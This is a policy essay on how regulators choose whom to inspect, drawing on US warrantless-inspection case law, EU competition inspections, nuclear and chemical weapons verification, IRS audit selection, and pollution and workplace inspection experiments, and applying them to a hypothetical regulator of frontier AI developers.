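Businesses in some industries can be inspected without a warrant. On 17 November 1982, police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the cars and parts he held. He had neither. The officers checked the identification numbers of vehicles and parts against a police computer and found that some were stolen. Their unit made 5 to 10 such inspections a day, and nobody could say at the trial why it had picked Burger's yard that day.

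In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a junkyard. It reasoned that people who enter a "closely regulated" industry have a reduced expectation of privacy, and set three conditions for inspecting them without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the law must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. An adequate substitute gives owners notice that inspectors will come and what they may examine, and limits the inspectors' discretion. The court thought surprise was crucial because stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly.

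In an earlier case about stone quarries, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court approved warrantless inspections under a law that required at least four visits a year to underground mines and two to surface mines. The Court also warned that inspections may be objectionable if they are so random or infrequent that an owner has no real expectation of them. The ruling is compatible with the commitment that game theorists recommend, in which the law fixes the rate of inspection and inspectors keep the dates secret. An agency that visited whenever it liked, at no stated rate, would be less likely to win in court.

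*Patel* narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days, and an operator who did not show them to the police faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, saying that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. It found that hotels, unlike these, are not inherently dangerous, and that most of the rules they follow resemble those for other businesses. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, Little read the judgment as restricting the earlier doctrine.

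Outside closely regulated industries, a business must have a chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing an inspection. The court did not expect this to burden officials much. Most firms consent, and officials can usually demand records with an administrative subpoena, which is often a simple form and requires no suspicion. A 2002 government report counted about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas. If officers reasonably suspect that a hotel will alter its register while a challenge is pending, they can guard the register until the hearing.

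For an AI developer, *Patel* would mean that an official could not demand the agent logs and immediately fine the company for not handing them over. The company could first ask a judge to narrow the demand. In the meantime, someone could delete the logs with a few commands. The equivalent of guarding a register might be an order to preserve the logs or copy them to storage that the developer cannot change. Officials who feared tampering from the start could also ask a judge for a warrant without notifying the developer.

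### Whether frontier AI could qualify

The best guide to whether a new industry counts as closely regulated is *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a decision by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Kansas allowed warrantless inspections of kennels, including one where Scott Johnson trained bird dogs at his home, and fined owners $200 if nobody let inspectors in within 30 minutes. The Tenth Circuit sent the question of whether dog training is closely regulated back to a lower court, with four factors to weigh: the industry's history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive its regulation is, whether other jurisdictions regulate it similarly, and whether it would threaten the public if left unregulated.

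Frontier AI has no history of warrantless inspections, which would normally weigh heavily against allowing them. But in *Dewey* the Supreme Court said that relying on history alone would produce absurd results, because officials could then never inspect a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power without a warrant. The Tenth Circuit took this to mean that a new industry posing a substantial new threat can qualify without any history of its own. A developer whose models can break into other companies' systems would struggle to argue that it poses no more danger than a hotel. Three federal appeals courts treat danger as one factor among several, while a fourth seems to require it.

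The extent of regulation is a bigger obstacle. A legislature cannot make an industry closely regulated just by ordering inspections, since every inspection law would then justify itself. The industry must also be subject to wider rules, such as licences, record-keeping duties and technical standards. Much of the US government's influence over frontier models has instead been informal. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the government's review of unreleased models is, given that officials applied export controls to Anthropic's latest model even though the company had given them an early look and cooperated. Such pressure may be strong, but developers can't learn from it that inspectors will come regularly and for stated purposes, as mine operators could from the mining law.

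A court would probably not treat frontier AI as closely regulated under informal arrangements like these, but it might well do so under a licensing law that set detailed safety standards and fixed the number of inspections per year. The Supreme Court may also change the test. In March 2026, Maine lobsterman Frank Thompson asked it to strike down a rule requiring a GPS tracker on his boat, after a lower court held that lobster fishing was closely regulated. Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026) described the case as a chance to clarify the category, and his lawyers were still filing arguments in July. State courts can be stricter than federal courts. New York's highest court rejected the exception for closely regulated industries under the state constitution in 1992, so a New York AI law could not safely depend on it.

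The label matters much less than the litigation over it suggests. Without it, a regulator can still send inspectors to a developer under a neutral plan and surprise the developer by getting a warrant in secret. The regulator has to persuade a judge that it followed the plan, which would take little time for a handful of companies.

### Surprise inspections in EU competition law

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can order a surprise inspection of a company without a warrant from an EU judge, but it first needs "sufficiently serious" evidence of an infringement. It often doesn't need a national judge's approval either, although some member states require it if officials may have to use force. An American safety agency, by contrast, needs a judge's approval but doesn't have to suspect a violation.

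*Roquette Frères* (2002) concerned a French starch company suspected of joining a cartel. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must give the national judge a detailed account of its suspicion and show that it holds solid evidence, so that the judge can check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive. But the judge may not demand the evidence itself, because the court accepted that handing over the file could lead to leaks and expose informants.

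Companies can challenge the evidence for an inspection afterwards, sometimes successfully. In February 2017 the Commission inspected the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché, which had formed a joint buying alliance. It suspected them of exchanging information about the discounts they obtained from suppliers, based on interviews with 13 suppliers, some of whom described similar demands from the two groups. It separately suspected them of exchanging information about their future commercial strategies, mainly because a Casino representative had attended a conference where Intermarché presented its plans to a large audience of suppliers.

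In 2020 the EU's General Court found the evidence about discounts sufficient. It found the evidence about strategies too weak, since it concerned talks in front of hundreds of people, an unlikely setting for collusion, and annulled the part of the inspection decisions that dealt with strategies. The companies appealed, and in March 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the rest. Officials had written only internal summaries of the supplier interviews, which EU rules required them to record properly. The court excluded the interviews, and the remaining evidence could not support an inspection. The suspicion about discounts may have been reasonable, but the Commission could no longer prove that it was.

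Inspectors cannot use evidence about one subject to justify searching for evidence about another. In 2012 the General Court cut back an inspection of the cable maker Nexans because the Commission had ordered a search covering all electric cables, but had evidence only about high-voltage underwater and underground ones. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015) the Court of Justice annulled two later inspections of the German railway company because officials on the first inspection had been briefed beforehand about an unrelated complaint and had found documents relating to it.

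Regulators can justify an inspection with evidence from outside the company. In July 2025 the General Court upheld most of a decision to inspect the tyre maker Michelin that drew on what tyre companies had told investors about prices. It annulled the part covering an earlier period because the evidence was too weak. An AI regulator bound by a similar standard, such as the "reason to suspect" test in the EU AI Act, could perhaps justify an inspection using a developer's published test results. But it would need to record every conversation with a worried employee. Evidence that a developer neglected security also might not allow the regulator to search for skipped safety tests.

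### Special inspections under nuclear safeguards

Courts determine when officials may inspect on suspicion, but officials may hesitate to do so even when the law allows it. The clearest examples come from international arms control, because the same agencies hold both routine and suspicion-based powers.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors make roughly 2,000 inspections a year, nearly all at sites that governments have declared. They count and measure the material, read instruments and compare the results with the official accounts. Under its standard agreement, the agency can also request a special inspection, including at undeclared places, if the information from the government and from routine inspections is inadequate. As written, this threshold is low because the agency does not need proof of wrongdoing.

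In May 1992 North Korea made its first declaration of nuclear material to the IAEA, reporting that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors sampled the equipment, and the plutonium's age pointed to several rounds of separation over about three years. American satellite photographs also showed two sites near the Yongbyon reactor that looked like nuclear waste stores. Any waste there could have revealed how much plutonium the country had really made. North Korea said the sites were military and unconnected with its nuclear programme.

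On 9 February 1993 the agency's director, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of the two sites, and North Korea refused. Later that month the agency's board looked at the satellite photographs and gave the country a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and a deal with the United States in 1994 postponed the inspection indefinitely. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

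The agency's suspicion in this case came largely from ordinary inspections. Without them, it would have had some photographs of buildings but no measured discrepancy. The special inspection failed because the agency could not compel entry. A national regulator can call on courts and police, so a company's refusal would be much less likely to succeed, though it might still move sensitive work abroad.

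The agency had already carried out one special inspection, in Romania in 1992. A new government had invited it to examine secret plutonium work under the previous dictatorship, so the agency was not accusing anyone in power. In 2007, Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. Syria admitted inspectors once and then refused further visits. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, but it never used its special inspection power to demand a return.

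Governments responded to the North Korean case by creating a less confrontational power. Under a protocol agreed in 1997, the IAEA can ask for "complementary access" to places that routine inspections do not reach, often with only a day's notice. It may do so to resolve a question or, at some sites, just to check that nothing undeclared is there. The agency uses this power regularly, and countries accept such visits more easily because a request doesn't imply that they have cheated.

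### The unused challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members an even stronger power. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the challenged country may not refuse. A request needs evidence of a possible violation. The convention's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The inspected country can still protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or negotiating which rooms inspectors enter. It may also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site.

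No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. Before the pandemic, the organisation that enforces it routinely inspected 241 industrial sites a year, and its staff have practised challenge inspections in exercises. The United States publicly accused several members of breaking the convention, and after Syria joined in 2013, the organisation's investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several chemical attacks. Governments responded with sanctions, fact-finding missions and repeated questions about Syria's declaration rather than requesting a challenge inspection.

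### The cost of an accusation

When officials inspect a firm or country on suspicion, everyone learns that they think something is wrong, whereas a routine inspection reveals little about its target. For a listed AI company, the news could lower the share price or alarm customers before inspectors have read any logs. The company will therefore fight a suspicion-triggered inspection harder than a routine one, and the regulator has to be ready to defend its reasons in public.

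An accusation also makes it embarrassing to find nothing. In the inspection game, a visit cost the regulator 1 and prevented harm worth 10, so it should inspect whenever the probability of a violation, s, is above 10%. Suppose that a fruitless inspection also costs it K in complaints, lawsuits and lost credibility. It will now inspect only if

10s > 1 + (1 − s)K.

If K is 10, the probability must exceed 55%. A signal that raised suspicion to 40%, like the good complaints in the earlier example, would no longer lead to an inspection, even though the legal threshold had not changed. Random inspections largely avoid this problem because nobody expects most of them to find anything. Arms inspectors face another problem because a country that has hidden its weapons well will cite a clean result as proof of innocence.

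Accusers may also have to reveal how they got their evidence. In 1993 the IAEA could make its case against North Korea only because the United States was willing to show other governments what its satellites could see. An AI regulator's source is more likely to be a person. If only five engineers knew that somebody had switched off a monitor, an inspector who asks for that monitor's records from the right date shows the company that the informant is probably one of those five. Under *Roquette Frères*, the Commission can keep its file from the judge, but a company can still draw conclusions from what inspectors ask to see.

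Some suspicion-based powers are used regularly. The European Commission carries out surprise inspections every year, and says publicly that an inspection does not imply guilt. It is a permanent authority dealing with companies, whereas a government that requests a challenge inspection is accusing another government that may retaliate. Frequent use also seems to make inspections less insulting. A 1986 agreement signed in Stockholm allowed European states, the United States and Canada to inspect one another's military activities if they doubted compliance. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year, and both Cold War blocs soon treated them as normal.

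Defenders of an unused inspection power reply that it may still deter violations. A country that knows inspectors can arrive anywhere may decide not to build a secret weapons plant, so no inspection is ever needed. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some support for this, since its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. But deterrence cannot explain why nobody requested an inspection when strong evidence of a violation showed that deterrence had already failed, as in Syria.

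Firms will also adjust their estimate of the risk of being caught. When signals appeared at 30% of violators and the regulator followed up every one, a fine of 3.3 times the gain was enough to deter. If the regulator acts on only one signal in ten, the detection probability falls to 3% and the fine has to be 33 times the gain. A new power might deter for a while because nobody knows how officials will use it, but developers learn more each time officials ignore a serious complaint.

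A legislature can reduce this hesitation by making inspection mandatory in certain cases. The American workplace safety law at issue in *Barlow's* lets employees report a suspected violation in writing, and if the government finds reasonable grounds to believe them, it "shall make a special inspection" as soon as practicable. Officials still have to judge whether the grounds are reasonable. If they decide that they are, they can tell the company that the law requires the visit, and they would need to explain themselves if they did not inspect.

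## Tax audits: random selection, risk scores and third-party reports

Tax agencies choose whom to audit at random, by predicted risk and on suspicion, and they audit enough people for researchers to compare the results. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some taxpayers at random, some because a formula predicts errors in their returns, and some because it has specific information about them. It can open an audit without evidence of wrongdoing, so the mix is largely a policy choice.

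### How the IRS chooses returns

The IRS runs its random audits through the National Research Program. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS groups taxpayers by income and by the tax credits they claim, then draws returns at random from each group. The total is about 15,000 returns a year. The IRS weights the results so that the sample represents the whole country. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, and the IRS uses the findings to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time.

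It also uses the random audits to build a scoring formula, the Discriminant Function or DIF. Statisticians look for the combination of figures that best separates returns needing a significant correction from the rest. New returns with high scores are then more likely to be audited, usually on a few specific issues instead of the whole return.

Other audits start with outside information. Employers and banks send the IRS records of what they paid each taxpayer. Computers compare these records with the taxpayer's return, and a mismatch can start an inquiry. A tip from a former business partner can also start one. DIF is a form of targeting, whereas a mismatch or a tip is a signal about one taxpayer.

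Bennett recounts in *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study* that for 14 years the IRS relied on random audit data from an earlier programme's survey of 1988 returns. When random audits resumed with 2001 returns, the IRS selected about 47,000 of them, according to *Tax Administration*, a 2003 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Samples have since become much smaller. Henderson and colleagues note pressure to cut them further, partly because random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong.

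How well DIF works is disputed. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) found that in most categories, the highest-scoring returns did not bring in more tax per audit than lower-scoring returns. The IRS declined to investigate why, and replied that its random audits supported the formula. TIGTA's comparison has a weakness, because the IRS presumably had other reasons to audit the low-scoring returns it chose. If those reasons were good, these returns would yield more tax per audit than low-scoring returns in general.

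### Training a score on suspicious cases

The same problem can ruin a risk score trained on cases the agency already found suspicious. Suppose an agency deals with 1,000 restaurants and 1,000 consultancies. Unknown to the agency, 20% of the restaurants and 30% of the consultancies underreport their income. It has audited many restaurants and found underreporting at 20% of them, but it has audited only five consultancies and found none, which would happen by chance about one time in six.

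A score trained on these records rates restaurants as risky and consultancies as safe, so all 100 of this year's audits go to restaurants. About 20 find underreporting, as the score predicted. The agency adds the results to its data and retrains the score, but it has learned nothing about consultancies. Next year it again audits only restaurants, and the results again seem to confirm the score.

The agency would have corrected the opposite mistake. If all five consultancies had cheated, it would have gone on to audit consultancies, found underreporting at about 30% of them, and lowered its estimate. An agency that trains a score only on the audits the score selects will therefore discover when it has been too suspicious of a group, but not when it has been too trusting.

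Tips also distort the data. Suppose the agency audits ten consultancies because former employees reported them, and finds that eight cheated. Unless the training data show which audits began with a tip, the score will put the risk for consultancies in general at 80%, almost three times the true figure.

Random audits remove both distortions. If the agency assigns 50 of its 100 audits at random among the 2,000 businesses, about 25 go to consultancies, and the agency finds underreporting in seven or eight of them. The chance that it finds none in those 25 audits is about 1 in 7,500. The IRS goes further and trains DIF only on random audits. This keeps the score free of selection bias, but it discards what the agency learned from its other audits.

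### Collecting revenue while measuring evasion

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, looked for a way to make each audit serve both purposes. In their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, a model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. The method groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It picks a bin by a lottery weighted towards those with higher predictions, then picks a return from it at random. One setting controls the strength of that weighting, and another gives every bin a minimum chance of selection, which works much like a minimum amount of random auditing.

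Riskier returns are more likely to come up, but the agency knows the chance it gave to each one, so it can correct for its own choices. If r is the extra tax found on an audited return, p the chance of selecting that return and N the number of returns, the estimated average for the whole population is

(1/N) × the sum of r/p over all audited returns.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Suppose the agency gives each of 1,000 restaurants a 15% chance of an audit and each of 1,000 consultancies a 5% chance. It will audit about 150 restaurants and find 30 cheating, and about 50 consultancies and find 15 cheating. The raw rate is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. Dividing the number of cheats found in each group by that group's chance of an audit gives 30/0.15 + 15/0.05, or 500 cheating businesses out of 2,000, which is the true rate of 25%.

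Researchers tested several methods of selecting tax returns for audit, using random audits from 2006 to 2014 whose results they already knew. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and received the results a year late.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias in the estimate of evasion | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
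| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Always choosing the highest predictions raised the most money but gave a badly biased estimate of evasion. Assigning about a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias by more than half and reduced revenue by only about 5%. That small loss is the study's most encouraging result for a regulator considering a minimum share of random inspections.

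Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied widely between runs. Its root mean square error, which combines bias and spread, was about 31%, compared with 10% for the mixture of high predictions and random audits. The researchers still prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because US budget guidance has called for statistically valid estimates, and because an agency using a biased method has no guarantee about the size of its error. They could measure the bias only because they had random audits to compare with.

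### Income that somebody else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

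The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or other third parties had reported to the authority, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither changed how much third-party-reported income people declared, presumably because there was little to correct.

American figures show a similar gap. The IRS estimates misreporting by how visible each kind of income is to it:

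| Kind of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Reported by a third party, with tax withheld, such as wages | 1% |
| Reported by a third party, with no tax withheld | 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting, such as many small business profits | 55% |

Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, gives the same two extremes for the 2022 tax year, when the projected tax gap was $696 billion. That projection relied partly on audits of 2014–2016 returns, and the IRS has delayed the update due in the autumn of 2025. A regulator of frontier developers would need newer data, because decade-old audits would predate the companies' first modern language models.

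The American figures alone do not prove that third-party reports make people more honest, because people who run their own businesses may differ from wage earners in more than the visibility of their income. British evidence is more mixed. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 randomly selected tax returns. More than a third of the people who had to file a return underreported what they owed. Third-party reports on a source of income did not predict whether people misreported it, but they did predict smaller errors.

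### Behaviour after an audit

Advani and co-authors also compared audited taxpayers with similar people who could have been audited but weren't. The comparison was fair because the tax authority had chosen whom to audit at random. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years after their audits. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers estimated this extra tax at 1.5 times what the audits themselves had recovered.

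Only people whose audits found errors changed their behaviour, whether or not they had to pay a penalty. The effect faded faster for income that fluctuates from year to year. This fits the explanation that the authority learns from an audit what somebody really earns, which makes later lies easier to spot for as long as that income stays roughly the same. The researchers also considered two other explanations. If audits had made people expect higher penalties, the effect should have been permanent, and if audits had made people expect more audits, it should have faded at the same speed for every kind of income.

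An inspection of an AI developer would also give the regulator baseline information, such as how many agents the company runs and which of them its monitors cover. But this information would soon go out of date, as it does for a taxpayer with a volatile income. The British result suggests that the regulator should visit often or require the company to report changes between visits.

Some laboratory experiments with students found that people cheat more just after an audit because they think another is unlikely. Psychologists call this the "bomb-crater effect", after soldiers who sheltered in craters believing that no shell would land in the same place twice. Advani and colleagues found no such effect among taxpayers. Those audits were chosen by lottery, so people had little reason to feel safe after one, whereas a firm that knows it will be inspected only once a year can feel safe until the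 next year.

However, the British authority's local audit teams never audited around a third of the taxpayers on the lists it sent them, mostly because the teams lacked resources. Taxpayers could not see this, but a handful of AI companies that talk to one another would soon notice if a regulator cancelled a third of its inspections.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used the IRS's internal accounts and staff time logs to measure how much the agency recovers from audits of people at different income levels. A 2023 version of the paper reports that an in-person audit of someone in the bottom half of the income distribution cost $5,218 on average and recovered 96 cents per dollar spent. An audit of someone in the top 0.1% cost $15,170 but recovered $6.29 per dollar. Auditors' wages for the hours they spent on enforcement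 were only a fifth of the total cost, so a legislature that budgets only for inspectors' hours will fund far too few inspections.

The researchers used random audits to estimate how much more tax people pay in the years after an audit. Over 14 years, the additional tax came to 3.2 times what the first audit had recovered. With this included, another dollar spent on audits brings in more than $12 from people in the top tenth by income and about $5 from those in the bottom half. The increase in later payments, relative to what the audit recovered, seemed similar across incomes, though there was too little data to be sure about the top 1%.

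These results support targeting, since random selection from the whole population would put most audits where they yield the least. But the British and American studies measure how audits affect the people audited, while the models of deterrence concern everyone else, who might comply for fear of an audit. The Danish letters tested that fear more directly, and they increased compliance among people who had the opportunity to cheat.

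### Evasion that random audits miss

Auditors can miss tax evasion even when they choose taxpayers at random. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined 105,167 random IRS audits from 2006 to 2013. The auditors found that taxpayers had left out 4.0% of their true income on average, but only 0.6% in the top 0.01% by income. The lower figure may reflect evasion that the auditors failed to detect.

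Other IRS records contradict the random audits' estimate that the top 0.01% evaded less than 0.05% of their taxes. The agency's ordinary audits reached 17% of this group each year and recommended $967 million a year in additional tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded 1.2% of its taxes.

Much of the missing money was abroad. From 2008 the US government took foreign banks to court, obtained records of secret accounts, and let people who came forward avoid prosecution. Tens of thousands came forward. In earlier random audits, examiners had checked whether 98 of these people were declaring foreign accounts as the law required, and had flagged fewer than five. The campaign, which was based on specific evidence, therefore found evasion that random audits had missed even among the people they examined.

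The rest of the undetected income was hidden in private businesses. Many rich Americans own companies that pass their profits on to the owners, who pay the income tax instead of the company. When an owner was randomly selected, the auditor usually checked the owner's return but not whether the company had reported its own income correctly. A separate, smaller programme of random audits examined one common type of these companies and found that they failed to report about 20% of their net income, five times as much as the audits of owners had detected.

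In the random audits, the top 1% of earners account for 11.4% of all unreported income. After adding estimates for hidden accounts and businesses, Guyton and colleagues put the share between about 20% and 44%. The range is wide because these estimates depend on assumptions about evasion that nobody has observed directly.

They explain the pattern with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost, for example to set up a shell company, to reduce the chance of detection. This is worthwhile for someone with a large amount to hide, especially if audits are frequent, as in Heyes's model of polluting factories. Concealment could also be worthwhile for a large AI developer, because the gain could be very large relative to the cost.

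Shallow random audits can therefore give false comfort. A risk score trained on their results would also treat successful offshore evaders as compliant. Guyton and colleagues stress that the fault lay in the procedures of the time and is not necessarily inherent in random audits. The deeper audits of companies support this view. An AI inspector who read only a developer's written policies and a summary of its logs would be like the auditor who never opened the company's books. Such an inspector could give a clean report to a developer that had moved its riskiest experiments to a contractor.

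### How the choice of target shifts the burden

Selection rules can also be unfair in ways their designers did not intend. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, even though it does not record taxpayers' race. Much of the difference arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers.

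Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing returns. They found that selecting those with the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. But the disparity tended to grow when the aim was to minimise the share of audits that find nothing, or to catch mistaken claims for credits instead of underreporting in general. It also tended to grow when the agency could audit only a limited number of the more complex returns claiming the income credit.

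Minimising fruitless audits favours errors that are easy to prove over errors that are large, even if it seems considerate towards honest people. By this measure, an audit with a 90% chance of finding a $500 mistake scores better than one with a 40% chance of finding $50,000, although the second would recover over 40 times as much on average. An AI inspectorate judged by the share of its visits that found a violation would have a similar incentive to visit small developers with untidy paperwork, where it could be sure of finding something, and to avoid long investigations of large developers.

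### Continuous examination of the largest companies

The closest parallel in taxation to inspecting a handful of frontier developers is the auditing of the biggest corporations. Until 2019 the IRS ran a programme that covered a little over 100 of them and generally kept them under continuous examination, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. These companies accounted for 82% of all adjustments proposed by examination teams in the IRS's large-business division.

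Under such a system, the regulator does not have to use a lottery or suspicion to decide whether to inspect a company, but it still has to decide what to examine. The IRS did not audit every return even in this small group. GAO reported in 1992 that the agency said it reviewed returns for likely revenue before leaving any out, so the continuous regime still involved targeting.

Constant examination did not settle what the companies owed. The IRS estimated at the time that they appealed about 90% of the tax its auditors recommended, and that it assessed only about 25% of the amounts under appeal. Even with all the unappealed tax included, the total was at most about a third of what auditors had recommended. The figures are old, but the reasons for them still apply. Large companies can afford to contest a finding, and much of the law they argue about is unclear. An AI regulator with permanent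 access to a developer would likewise need rules precise enough for its findings to be upheld on appeal.

The IRS has since moved away from continuous examination. *Large Corporate Compliance program (LCC)* describes a shift to risk-based audits, with data analysis used to choose among the largest corporate taxpayers. The IRS's internal manual later listed higher audit rates for the largest corporations among the agency's goals, because those rates "have been too low". This suggests that an agency that gives up a fixed commitment to examine its largest firms may end up examining them less than it thinks it should. It does not prove that the old system was better, since the IRS also had smaller budgets.

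### Few firms and no common unit of error

The IRS can learn from random audits because it has millions of taxpayers to sample. Suppose there are 20 AI developers, eight of them are breaking a rule, and the regulator inspects five at random. It has about a 1 in 20 chance of finding no violations. Five inspections also produce far too little data to train a risk score. Random inspections can still deter developers, but the regulator should not expect them to show how widespread violations are.

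Tax errors can also be measured in dollars, so an agency can add up the amounts from different audits and judge its selection rule by the total. There is no agreed way to compare a skipped test for dangerous capabilities with a week of missing logs, so an AI regulator would have to assign its own weights to violations before it could tell whether one way of choosing inspections worked better than another.

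The biggest difference between tax audits and AI inspections is independent reporting. Employers report wages to the tax authority whether or not the worker wants them to. Few outsiders report on a developer's safety tests, though cloud providers and others might be able to. A regulator therefore learns about those tests mostly from the developer, much as the tax authority learns about small business profits mostly from the owner. Americans misreport those profits by 55%, but that figure doesn't predict what AI companies would do, because they have many employees who would know about a lie and could expose it.

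Statistical methods from taxation may be more useful inside a single developer than across the industry. A company that runs thousands of agents produces a great many logs. An inspector could sample them, giving every session a known chance of selection and risky-looking sessions a higher one, then weight the results as Henderson and colleagues do. This would give an unbiased estimate of, say, how often agents worked without the required supervision. But it would cover only the sessions that the company had logged, just as random tax audits missed undeclared Swiss accounts.

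## Pollution and workplace inspections: discretion, random visits and predictable schedules

In August 2009 the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, began an experiment on its own inspections. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the agency to randomly divide 960 plants into two equal groups. Officials kept inspecting one group as they saw fit. The other group received about twice as many inspections, with the extra ones assigned at random.

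The extra visits achieved little. The researchers measured pollution at the plants after the experiment, and the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) gives the share of readings below the legal limit and below several multiples of it:

| Readings below | Without extra inspections | Change with extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| The legal limit | 61.4% | +3.7 points |
| Twice the limit | 81.3% | +1.4 points |
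| Five times the limit | 92.8% | +0.3 points |
| Ten times the limit | 97.5% | No change |

Only the first change is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only barely. A few plants near the limit seem to have fallen below it, but the very high readings hardly changed.

The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections belonged to the experiment, and they treated both groups alike, so leniency towards the randomly inspected plants doesn't explain the result. A likelier explanation is that inspections often had no consequences. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but officials left the plant alone in 83% of their decisions about what to do next. Even when the latest reading was more than five times the limit, they did so about 70% of the time. In Becker's terms, the lottery raised the probability of detection for many plants that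 had little reason to fear a penalty.

Random visits also found fewer extreme violators than visits the officials chose themselves. The experiment could not show how much this mattered, because it changed both the number of visits and how they were chosen. Duflo and colleagues therefore built a model of the regulator and the plants, and estimated its main quantities from the experiment. In their simulations, inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

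Part of that advantage arises because, in the model, a plant that cleans up cuts its pollution by a certain proportion. If the proportion is 30%, cleaning up prevents 30 tonnes at a plant emitting 100 tonnes but only 3 at a plant emitting 10. The dirtiest plants also faced the heaviest penalties, so they had more reason to clean up.

### What the officials knew

Officials could exploit this only if they had some idea which plants were dirtiest. They acted as if they did. They inspected half of the plants less than once a year on average, but might inspect the plants they expected to be the worst ten times a year.

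The researchers tested this knowledge against their own pollution measurements, which they had not shown to the regulator. Among plants outside the extra-inspection group, those with readings more than five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections over the following year than compliant plants, a large difference when the average was 1.4. The difference remained after Duflo and colleagues controlled for the regulator's own recent readings and penalties, so the officials knew something that was not in those records. They might have seen smoke, heard from neighbours or known which managers cut corners, but the data do not distinguish between these possibilities.

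The officials' information was still poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions. In simulations with 900 imaginary plants, when officials could observe only 15% of the variation in pollution, the best policy was to concentrate visits on the few plants that looked dirtiest. When they could observe 60%, it was better to visit more of the plants that looked moderately dirty, some of which could clean up cheaply.

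However, the imaginary plants could not disguise the pollution that officials observed. Real plants cannot easily disguise some of the relevant signs either, such as their size, industry or how much wastewater they produce. An AI developer has far more control over what a regulator sees, because it writes the system cards and incident reports itself.

The Gujarat result also supports targeting inspections, but it does not support a legal requirement of suspicion. Officials' hunches improved their choices, but many of these hunches would probably have been too weak to satisfy a court. Such a requirement would therefore have ruled out some of the visits that made discretion valuable.

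### Random safety inspections in California

Random inspections had better results in Californian workplaces. From 1996 to 2006, the state's safety agency randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), which was testimony to Congress, describes a study by Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. They compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, wages or sales, and slightly fewer of the inspected firms went out of business.

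The lottery removed a common source of error. Inspectors often visit a workplace after a serious accident, and injuries usually fall afterward whether or not anyone inspects. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore credit inspections with a decline that would have happened anyway.

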